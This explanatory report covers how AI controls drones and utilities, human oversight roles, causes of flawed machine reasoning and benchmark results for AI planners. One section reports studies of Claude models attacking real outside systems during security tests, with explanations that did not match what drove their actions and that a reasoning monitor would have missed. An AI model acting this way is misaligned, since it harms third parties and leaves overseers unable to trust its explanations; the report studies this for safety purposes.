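# Governing AI-Controlled Drones and Critical Infrastructure: Authorisation, Limits, Oversight and Law

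## How AI comes to control drones and infrastructure

An AI controller is an AI system whose output moves a drone or changes the state of infrastructure, for example by opening a valve or starting a pump. The output may go straight to the machine or to a person who approves it first. Engineers build the control of both drones and waterworks around the same cycle: measure, work out what is going on, choose an action, act, and measure again. Ordinary computers have run that cycle for decades, and even a household thermostat runs all of it. Models trained on data now do some of the steps that engineers used to write as rules or people used to do themselves. The steps that models do differ a good deal between a drone and a power company.

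### Inside a drone

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Someone on the ground may fly it by video link, or set a route and leave the rest to the onboard computer. The computer's work has five steps: sensing, position estimation, object recognition, mission planning and flight control. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) describes the conventional design as a pipeline of perception, planning and control, in which each stage uses the output of the one before.

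Sensing has changed least. Cameras, gyroscopes, accelerometers and a satellite receiver supply raw readings without a learned model. The drone usually estimates its position with conventional mathematics that combines the satellite fix with readings from the motion sensors. Jamming and faked satellite signals disrupt this method, so Ukraine's long-range strike drones also use computer vision, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Software works out the position by matching the roads, rivers and contours under the camera to satellite images loaded before take-off. A drone without stored images can build its own map as it flies. Sharma and Pursiainen explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that the weak point of this approach is matching new landmarks to old ones, because a wrong match can make both the map and the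 position wrong.

Learned models are close to standard for object recognition on drones. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot picks an object on the screen and the software keeps the drone flying towards it after jamming cuts the video link. Much of this vision software builds on free programs such as YOLOv8, an object detector. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells vision modules for roughly $70, told the paper that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products, though these are preliminary figures from the seller. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the same paper that such software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had worked out how to make it tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The pilot makes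 that judgement in last-mile targeting, but not in every design. In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, describes an intercepted Russian drone that sent and received no signals and could find and attack targets on its own.

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have begun to appear in mission planning. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had mostly applied them to isolated components of small aircraft, such as path planning for toy drones. In the paper's own system, an LLM interprets an instruction in everyday language, and other components choose the places to visit, generate waypoints, compute a trajectory and monitor the flight. *Recent Advances in Transformer and Large Language Models for UAV Applications* (2025) describes a similar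 sequence: the LLM combines sensor features with the instruction, a planning module turns the result into a trajectory, and a navigation and control module turns the trajectory into motor commands, so the LLM never drives the motors directly. In a US military trial, the LLM would be even further removed from control of the aircraft. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the project as saying that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not fly the swarm or take part in targeting.

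Flight control, the last step, turns "go to this point" into motor speeds. Most autopilots do this with a cascade of simple controllers, each correcting one kind of error. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues replaced the whole cascade in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with a neural network they had trained in a simulator. It tracked positions about equally well in simulation and in real flight. PX4 now offers neural control to anyone, though its *Neural Network Control* page still marks the feature "Experimental".

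Small, narrow models do nearly all of this onboard work because general-purpose models remain too large and too slow for most drones, according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the research organisation GovAI.

### Inside a utility

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or change physical processes. Utilities commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from 0 (the machinery) to 5 (the corporate network).

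A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeatedly reads a few sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. A remote terminal unit (RTU) does much the same at a distant site, such as a substation, and reports back. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many controllers, shows them on operators' screens and sends commands back to the controllers. A distributed control system does this within a single plant. There is often also a separate safety system, whose only function is to bring the process to a safe condition, for example by shutting it down, when a measurement passes a limit. Safety systems have traditionally run on fixed logic.

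CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies, pairs each level with uses of AI:

| Level | What sits there | An example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves, breakers | Readings that train models at higher levels |
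| 1: local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | A small pre-trained model inside a controller that flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | A model that spots early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Site-wide monitoring, stores of past readings | A model that predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
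| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | AI that speeds up paperwork, or searches plant and office data together for signs of an attack |

At the business levels, for example, the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to streamline parts of the process for connecting new power projects, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.

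According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. That division was already becoming less strict in 2026. The Electric Power Research Institute's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents a tool that lets control-room staff ask questions about live alarm data in plain English, and its latest version adds basic suggested actions. A program's level is also a poor guide to its influence. For example, an outside company's software can set the blowers in a treatment plant if someone has given it a connection and permission to send commands.

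### Automation, autonomy and the person's place

An automated machine carries out steps that somebody fixed beforehand, while an autonomous one chooses its own steps towards a goal, within any limits people have set. Neither automation nor autonomy is the same as AI, although the Kyiv Independent noted that people in Ukraine's weapons industry often use "AI" and "autonomy" interchangeably. For example, a protective relay trips a breaker without human approval, but it contains no learned model. A chatbot that summarises alarms does contain a very large learned model, even though it controls no equipment.

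Drones can also be autonomous in some tasks but not others. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* speaks of "task-level autonomy", meaning automatic tracking, assisted navigation, guidance in the final approach and visual lock. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that drone autonomy in US forces still needs significant involvement from pilots.

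For infrastructure, the more useful distinction is between advisory use, where the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out, and closed-loop control, where the AI repeatedly measures, decides and acts without a person approving each action. Wastewater treatment plants use AI in both ways. Their blowers push air into tanks where bacteria break down pollutants, and use more than half of a plant's electricity. A plant may breach its discharge limits if the tanks get too little air, and it wastes power if they get too much.

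At Agua Nueva, one of three US wastewater plants in *WRF 5121 Final Report Overview*, software recommends oxygen settings twice a day. Operators at all three plants get recommendations by email or on a web page and make any changes themselves, because cybersecurity concerns ruled out letting the software control the plants directly. US practice generally seems to favour this approach. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* also describes tools that inform operators but leave them in control.

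French plants have gone further and let AI control equipment directly. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) studied software from the startup Purecontrol at plants run by the water company Veolia. The software predicts incoming pollution from sensor readings, laboratory samples and weather forecasts, works out when to run the blowers given the price of electricity, and sends the settings to the plant's automation. The study covered 164 plants and used the staggered roll-out and unplanned interruptions to isolate the software's effect. Full AI control cut electricity use by 5.4% and spending on it by 8.2%, and compliance with water-quality limits improved if anything. This is decent evidence that direct AI control saves money, but the comparison is with fixed thresholds, so it doesn't show how much an operator following good advice could have saved. That depends partly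 on how often the operator would have to act. A competing system from SUEZ, another French water company, recalculates its plan every 15 minutes, so someone would have to approve 96 plans a day.

A person's role in overseeing an AI system has three standard names. A human *in* the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human *on* the loop watches and can intervene. A human *out of* the loop does neither. Sharma and Pursiainen match these roles to tasks on infrastructure. They call for human approval of decisions where a mistake could do major harm, such as restoring service after a failure, and for human supervision of steady operation. They leave people out of the loop where people are too slow, as in balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds. They add a fourth role, the human in command, who sets the goals and limits for whichever of the other arrangements is used.

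Advisory use keeps a human in the loop by definition. Under closed-loop control, the human is on the loop if someone is really watching the system and out of the loop if no one is.

DroneXL (2026) describes a Lockheed Martin test that kept a human in the loop at the planning step. The AI replanned a mission in flight, the operator made the decision, and the mission continued with a different vehicle. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the same division of roles for weapons. In current US concepts, AI may help detect, identify or rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to engage. The journal also discusses an unconfirmed report of a combat test in which the machine made that decision.

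### One product, two categories

A product can move from one category to another. At the French treatment plants, the same blowers and sensors can be under closed-loop AI control one day and under fixed rules the next. Every plant has three modes. In the first, local controllers follow thresholds that engineers fixed when they commissioned the plant. In the second, which usually lasts two to three months, Purecontrol sets the thresholds centrally while its models learn from the plant's data. In the third, the AI runs the aeration. Plant management can permit or forbid this through an authorisation setting, and a lost connection or a gap in the required manual sampling can also return the plant to an earlier mode. In Abitbol and colleagues' data, the AI was in control only 58% of the time on average after its first activation.

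The second case is a remotely controlled machine gun made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Its AI detects and tracks people, but it has no automatic firing option because of the risk of shooting friendly troops. "We can enable it," a company representative told the BBC, adding that the firm first needed more experience and feedback from ground forces. As sold, the gun has a human in the loop for every shot. With automatic fire enabled, it could look the same from the outside but would be an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated.

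Software can even change during a flight. Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests* reports that the team testing the MQ-20 Avenger, a large US drone, could switch between autonomy programs mid-mission. An approval that names only the aircraft would not specify which program may fly it.

### What kind of AI

Four kinds of software turn up in these systems, and they go wrong in different ways.

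Fixed rules are instructions that an engineer wrote, such as starting the blower when the oxygen falls below a set value. They still run most PLCs, and an engineer can read them line by line. In the French plants, staff rarely updated the thresholds, so the plants routinely used more air than the bacteria needed and still risked breaching their limits during sudden loads.

Predictive machine learning uses patterns in past data to estimate something, such as tomorrow's demand or the identity of an object in a video frame. It is the most widely used kind of AI in this field in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes its value for forecasting and for real-time recommendations to operators. Drone vision is also predictive machine learning, as is the French aeration software, which combines neural networks with older statistical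 methods.

Large language models take in text, and increasingly images, and generate a response. Their builders usually add some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, which can cause problems in a control room. Around physical systems, the models usually convert information from one form to another, such as a spoken order into drone instructions or a long list of alarms into a readable explanation.

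AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, often with a language model choosing the next one. At the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, agents take under eight minutes each night to review more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day. Human reviewers keep the final authority. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at the vendor. EPRI has agents that configure and run grid planning studies after an engineer approves the scope of work. For drones, *AerialClaw* (2026) is an open-source framework in which a language-model agent interprets a mission, picks flying skills and adapts to what happens. It runs in simulators, with real-world deployment listed as future work. In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic asked a model to control a real quadcopter in an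 indoor experiment.

For now, narrow predictive models act on equipment directly, while language models and agents mostly prepare something for a person to approve. This division is a matter of practice, and the French authorisation setting suggests that little engineering may be needed to go from preparing an action to taking it.

### Three questions for any AI controller

Governing such a system comes down to who permits it to act, what limits it, and who watches it.

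Different parties can control whether an AI system has permission to act. At a Veolia plant, local management grants permission and can withdraw it; with the DevDroid gun, the manufacturer has so far withheld it from everyone. Limits can be built into the software, as when Purecontrol's program minimises electricity cost subject to water-quality constraints, or imposed from outside it, as when the plant returns to conventional control after losing its connection. Oversight may currently be weaker than either permission or limits. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

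## What flawed reasoning is, and what it is not

An AI controller's reasoning is flawed when the chain from data and goals to action contains a false belief, a bad inference or a wrong goal, while the hardware and software run as built. "Belief" here means an estimate that the program acts on, such as the oxygen level in a tank or the identity of an object in a video frame. An inference is a step from one estimate to another, or from an estimate to an action. The goal is whatever the program scores its options against, which may not be exactly what its owner wants.

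A program can reason badly without being conscious or containing a learned model, since an engineer can write a bad inference into a fixed rule years before it does any harm. Flawed reasoning doesn't have to cause damage either. If aeration software wrongly estimates that the bacteria have enough air, it has reasoned badly, even if heavy rain dilutes the sewage that day and the plant stays within its limits.

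### Other causes of the same damage

A drone can crash because of a hardware failure, such as a burnt-out motor, and the remedy is a better part, a spare or more frequent maintenance. It can also crash because of hostile interference, which calls for protection against the attacker. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, describes how the US Air Force lost an MQ-9, a large military drone, in 2023 after a Russian jet flew very close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller.

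Misuse by an operator is not flawed reasoning either. Cummings also mentions a person who connected ChatGPT to a gun that responded to voice commands. The program did what its user wanted, so it made sense to act against the user, and OpenAI cut off the person's access.

Flawed reasoning is hardest to distinguish from a sound decision that turns out badly. Suppose software estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an overload if a power line is taken out of service for repair that day. It recommends the repair, and the overload happens. If the estimate was good and the repair was worth the risk, the software needs no correction. Changing it might do harm, for example by delaying repairs until the line fails. A single overload can't show whether the estimate was good. To check that, someone has to count the overloads across all the days with a one-in-a-thousand forecast.

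A failure can also have more than one cause. Someone who fakes a satellite signal is interfering with the drone, but a drone that accepts a sudden jump of 50 kilometres while its motion sensors register a steady hover is also reasoning badly. Cummings sees the MQ-9 loss in a similar way. The aircraft had no rules for such an encounter, and time delays kept its remote crew from stepping in. A drone able to reason under uncertainty would have changed course, speed or height. When there are two causes, it is usually worth treating both. For example, checking satellite position against motion sensors protects a drone from both a broken receiver and an attacker.

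Once investigators find that a program's reasoning was at fault, they still have to work out which part to repair, because different flaws need different repairs. For example, more training data may help a program that mistakes trucks for tanks, but it won't correct a wrong goal. Most cases involve one or more of five kinds of flaw.

### False perception and the base rate

In false perception, the sensor works but the software misinterprets its data. Cummings gives the example of a drone whose vision software labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. On a reconnaissance flight the mistake may not matter much, but on a strike mission it could kill the people in the truck. In a water network, a model that detects leaks by sound might mistake the noise of a new pump for a burst main and close the valve to a street that has no leak.

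Even an excellent detector's alerts will mostly be wrong if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its software flags 99% of real targets (its sensitivity is 99%) and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Other objects | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All objects | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

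Out of about 110 detections, about 10 are real, so a detection is right about 9% of the time (9.9 divided by 109.8). A commander who hears "99%" and treats each detection as 99% certain makes a bad inference, in addition to the detector's own mistakes. A planning program that takes the detector's output as fact makes the same bad inference.

The detector would look far better in a test that used 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects. It would flag 4,950 of the targets and 50 of the other objects, so 99% of its detections would be right. A buyer should ask what share of the test objects were real targets, and whether the share in the field will be similar.

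Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even at 100% a detection would be right only about 9% of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 50%. Adding a second check with the original error rates would raise it to about 91%, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two cameras feeding the same model don't, because if the model misidentifies a truck from one camera, it will probably misidentify it from the other.

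The same arithmetic applies to a utility whose software screens 10,000 readings, 10 of which show real faults. Staff would get about ten false alarms for every real one, and might reasonably stop paying attention.

### Sound logic on bad data

Sometimes the software draws the right conclusion from its input, but the input is wrong or out of date. If a reservoir's level sensor sticks at "low", a program that pumps in water whenever the level is low will keep pumping until the reservoir overflows.

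Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, gives the times. Ground crews looked for obstacles at about 6:58 and found none that would interrupt operations. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone, on a route planned at about 200 feet, struck it at 9:49. The second struck while the crane operator was still examining the effects of the first collision. The crews' next scan was due around midday. Amazon said it was confident that there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. That may well be true, and it is compatible with flawed reasoning, because the flight plan depended on the belief that the route was clear, which had been false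 for almost two hours. The remedy is more current obstacle data or a drone that can detect cranes itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a much deadlier case. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that could push the nose down. MCAS followed a fixed rule and had no learned model. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. During manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS compared a sensor's reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) with a threshold. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS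 acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor was poorly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor read about 59° higher than the right. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

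MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The faulty sensor was a hardware failure, but accepting its reading while a second sensor on the same aircraft disagreed was a flaw in the reasoning. "Run as built" in the definition therefore has to refer to the controller, not to every part that feeds it. Properly calibrating the sensor on flight 610 might have saved that flight, but it would not have helped flight 302, where another aircraft's sensor gave a false reading to the same rule.

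Boeing's safety analysis also relied on the false belief that pilots would quickly recognise and counter unintended MCAS activation, which the company therefore rated "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without imitating a faulty sensor, so they left out the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the real crews faced at the same moment. On the flight before the accident, the same aircraft had the same fault, but the pilots switched off the powered stabiliser trim and landed.

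MCAS was one of several causes. The Indonesian final report listed nine contributing factors, and AIN (2019) mentions maintenance lapses and poor crew coordination as well as the design. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, names three safety issues with MCAS itself: the single sensor, the repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. To address these, the program could compare both sensors, act once instead of repeatedly, and have less power to move the stabiliser.

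A similar failure has occurred in drones, without casualties. In December 2024, two Amazon drones cut power to their own propellers during tests in Oregon, at heights of 217 and 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had indicated that the drones were on the ground. Stopping the propellers after landing is sound logic. The article attributes the false readings to a software update that made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, and notes that the model lacked a backup sensor its predecessor had carried. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* adds that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, so the rain explanation is doubtful. The evidence that the update was at fault is stronger, since the probable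 cause reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

### Unfamiliar conditions and wrong goals

A learned model is most reliable on cases that resemble its training data. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the standard terms "interpolation" for predicting cases that the training data supports well and "extrapolation" for predicting cases where it offers little or no support. A drone's object detector trained on footage of green fields may have to extrapolate over snow, and an electricity demand model trained on ten mild winters may have to extrapolate during a record freeze. Unless someone has built in a check for unfamiliar input, the model's answers in these conditions will look like all its others. More varied training data helps, but nobody can collect examples of everything,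 so the controller also needs a way to detect unfamiliar conditions and a safe fallback when it does.

Ordinary sensors can have the same problem. Amazon did not discover that dust could interfere with its drones' altitude sensors until it had flown them in the Arizona desert, according to FLYING.

A wrong or incomplete goal is a different problem, because the program may still perceive and predict well. If an engineer left one pollutant out of the water-quality limits in the French aeration software, the program could save money by letting that pollutant through, and a more accurate model would only do this more efficiently. Similarly, in last-mile drone targeting, software whose only goal is to reach the object the pilot selected will carry on if a family walks up to that object after the video link is lost. The remedy in both cases is to change the program's goal or add conditions for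 stopping.

### False beliefs about the situation and about authority

A controller can read its sensors correctly and still be wrong about its situation. For example, an agent tested for months in a simulator might keep treating its flights as simulated after someone connects a real aircraft. An agent at a power company might send switching commands to the live grid, believing it to be a training copy. It might also reach a neighbouring utility's equipment over the network and assume it has permission because it can get in.

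The best evidence on errors of this kind comes from cybersecurity. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. None of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack.

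Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged three of the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had attacked real systems that they took for part of the exercise. If that were the full explanation, better isolation of the tests would be most of the remedy. In September the company withdrew that account. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. If that is right, the models need correcting too.

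The revised diagnosis rests partly on an experiment with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence that the original had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classed 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly done so in its written reasoning about 1% of the time. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it read it differently in the middle of a task. An unreleased research model went further and tested for itself whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was working inside a replica of the entire internet.

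Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company, but believed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns and about 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model lacked a correct belief about its authority, which a utility could supply by stating exactly which equipment an agent may touch.

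But such statements can become less effective over several turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

These findings come from a company studying its own models, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation. AI graders classified much of the material, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

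### Right actions and misleading explanations

Suppose a detector has learned to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them. It might be right about every picture in a test, then miss a tank parked on tarmac and flag a tractor in a field. Under the definition, its reasoning was flawed even when it was right. Millière and Buckner call this being right for the wrong reasons, and they warn that a system can do well on a benchmark by exploiting shallow regularities in the data. An accident-free record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if it all comes from one kind of place.

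An AI can also do the right thing by luck. Anthropic's research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When researchers reran the episode from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so someone who saw only the original run would have judged it far too favourably.

A second difficulty is that a model's stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. If that belief was what allowed it to proceed, weakening the belief should have made it more cautious. At one decision point, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead at about the same rate, roughly 45%. The stated belief therefore can't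 have had much influence on the decision, though it had some. An unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

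This matters for anyone who supervises an AI by reading its explanations. Anthropic tested software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it, like the model, to treat the situation as if nothing real was at stake. A control-room engineer who approves an agent's recommendation because the explanation is convincing runs a similar risk. A better check is to change one piece of the input, run the system again and see whether the action changes. An agent that recommends closing a valve "because pressure is falling" should stop recommending it when the pressure is steady.

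Sound reasoning can also come with a false explanation. A route planner may choose a good route through valid calculations while a language model attached to it writes a made-up justification. The choice of route isn't flawed, but the false explanation becomes part of the chain as soon as a person relies on it to approve or reject the route.

### Whether language models reason at all

The term "flawed reasoning" implies that the machine reasons, which is disputed for language models. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that they don't. Højer describes a language model as a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It has learned regularities from its training data, some of which look like logic, but nothing in its training guarantees consistency. Højer would call the process "inference",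 in the statistician's sense of generalising from data. Cummings is also sceptical, on practical grounds, and cites a finding that GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts without substantial human help. Much of that evidence concerns GPT-4, which is several generations old by late 2026.

On the other side, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs and intentions. Millière and Buckner don't go that far, but they reject one common argument against reasoning in language models as a "redescription fallacy". Developers first train a model to predict the next token, but that doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it does. Højer's argument seems open to this objection. Any computer with a finite memory produces its next output from its current state, even one running a flawless logic program, so describing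 a system this way can't by itself settle whether it reasons.

Experiments partly support each side. In 2025 Apple researchers reported that models built for reasoning failed on harder puzzles, and critics replied that the tests were unfair. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, and limits on the length of their answers didn't fully explain why. They easily solved very large versions of the other, a river-crossing puzzle, once the team had removed the impossible ones.

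Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) say in *How LLMs Might Think* that an incorrect inference is still an inference, so a system that reasons badly is still reasoning. A pupil who gets a proof wrong, for example, has still drawn a conclusion. However, they suspect that if language models think, the models do so only by association, with one idea leading to the next.

Governance mostly doesn't depend on whether a system reasons in a philosopher's sense. Engineers can see that MCAS's chain from sensor reading to action was defective, and repair it, without settling that question. The same is true of the small vision models that recognise objects for drones.

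There may be one exception. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference partly by what can change it, and they hold that only certain non-rational interventions can change associations. If language models work purely by association, then explaining to a model why a limit exists may change its behaviour less than its fluent agreement suggests. But an operator can measure that effect without settling the philosophical question, as Anthropic did with its reminders. On Højer's account, a consistent model should also give almost the same output when someone rewords its input without changing the logic, so a tester can phrase one instruction in twenty equivalent ways and count how often the drone's route or the valve setting changes.

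## What tests show about AI planners for drones and infrastructure

Researchers test an AI planner by giving it control of a drone, a robot or a simulated utility and counting how often it completes its task. Some tests also record what it hits or overloads. In the two largest drone tests of 2026, the best general-purpose models completed between a third and two thirds of simulated missions. Models with extra training on flight data did much better in some other tests. The results for infrastructure are mixed. One language-model agent greatly reduced flooding from a simulated sewer network, while another was worse than a simple script at finding dangerous failures on a power grid.

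### Flying a drone from one instruction

A drone told to report the number plate of a red car has to find the car, fly to where the plate is readable, read it and stop. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on missions like this in a simulator. None had been trained specifically to fly drones. At each step, the model received up to three camera images and chose a direction and a distance. Most missions had a limit of 20 moves.

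Each model attempted 30 missions three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 34.8%, and 18 of the 22 models completed fewer than 10%. Two people using the same images and text commands as the models completed 70%, and three people with ordinary keyboard control completed 84.4%. The clumsy interface therefore explains some, but less than half, of the gap between models and people.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also hit something on 4.3% of its moves. Gemini Robotics 1.6 completed nearly as many missions (32.2%) but had collisions on only 0.1% of moves, so success rate is a poor guide to safety. Collisions don't end the mission in this simulator, so a flight counted as successful could include a crash that would have destroyed a real drone.

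The typical error varied by model. GPT-5.4 most often drifted or circled until it ran out of moves. Gemini 3 Flash more often reached the right area and then misidentified the object or failed to complete the task. Better vision alone probably wouldn't fix these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 judged distance from a single image more accurately than the other models, but it completed 3.3% of missions.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task, which was to fly to a named object and announce arrival. The object could be in view or behind the drone, and it was sometimes moving. Ten models flew 160 times each in simulation, and five of them also flew a small real drone 20 times each.

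| Model | Time per decision | Success in simulation | Success on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 seconds | 64.4% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 seconds | 46.2% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 seconds | 21.2% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0.6 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B with flight training | 0.6 seconds | 31.2% | 55% |

In the real flights, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached nine of ten stationary targets and none of ten moving ones. It recognised the moving targets but responded too slowly to follow them, and delays in the video and command links made this worse. The smallest model, after training on synthetic flight data, reached five of the ten moving targets. Its overall lead over Gemini, 11 successes to 9, could easily be due to chance, but the difference on moving targets is less likely to be.

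Smaller models often flew to the right place but failed to announce that they had arrived. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to the target in 63% of its simulated runs, but completed only 21%. The scoring was also lenient, since one correct announcement of arrival was enough, even after several wrong ones. A delivery drone that dropped its parcel at the first announcement might do considerably worse.

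Training a model for flight helps a great deal. In *KinoUAV* (2026), it raised one model's success rate from 3.7% to 89.3% and cut its collision rate from 32.8% to 6.0%, with the same low-level flight controller. Those figures are from the benchmark's "Test Seen" part, which presumably resembles the training data, so performance in unfamiliar places could be lower. The specialised system in *Fly as Instructed* (2026) reached its goal in 83.7% of 521 test flights, against 45.3% for the strongest earlier system. But it had collisions on roughly one flight in eight (86.8% were collision-free), which a delivery company could hardly accept.

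Some collisions come from basic mistakes. In *VLN-Pilot* (2026), GPT and Gemini lined up a simulated drone with a doorway and sometimes hit the frame because they had not allowed for the drone's width. A planner can also avoid collisions and still be unsafe. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), language models had to arrange several drones in formation, with ten runs per model. GPT did best, with six successful runs and three collisions in total. Claude and Grok rarely collided but never completed the mission, in some cases because they failed to land the drones or shut them down.

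### Directing a robot indoors

A slow ground robot is easier to test than a drone in a real building. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested how well six language models could direct a wheeled robot through the stages of delivering butter to someone. The models could drive and turn the robot, send it to a point on a map, take photographs and exchange messages with people. Each model tried six tasks, five times each.

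Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 40%. Three people using the same tools averaged 95%, although they didn't know the tasks or the building's layout in advance.

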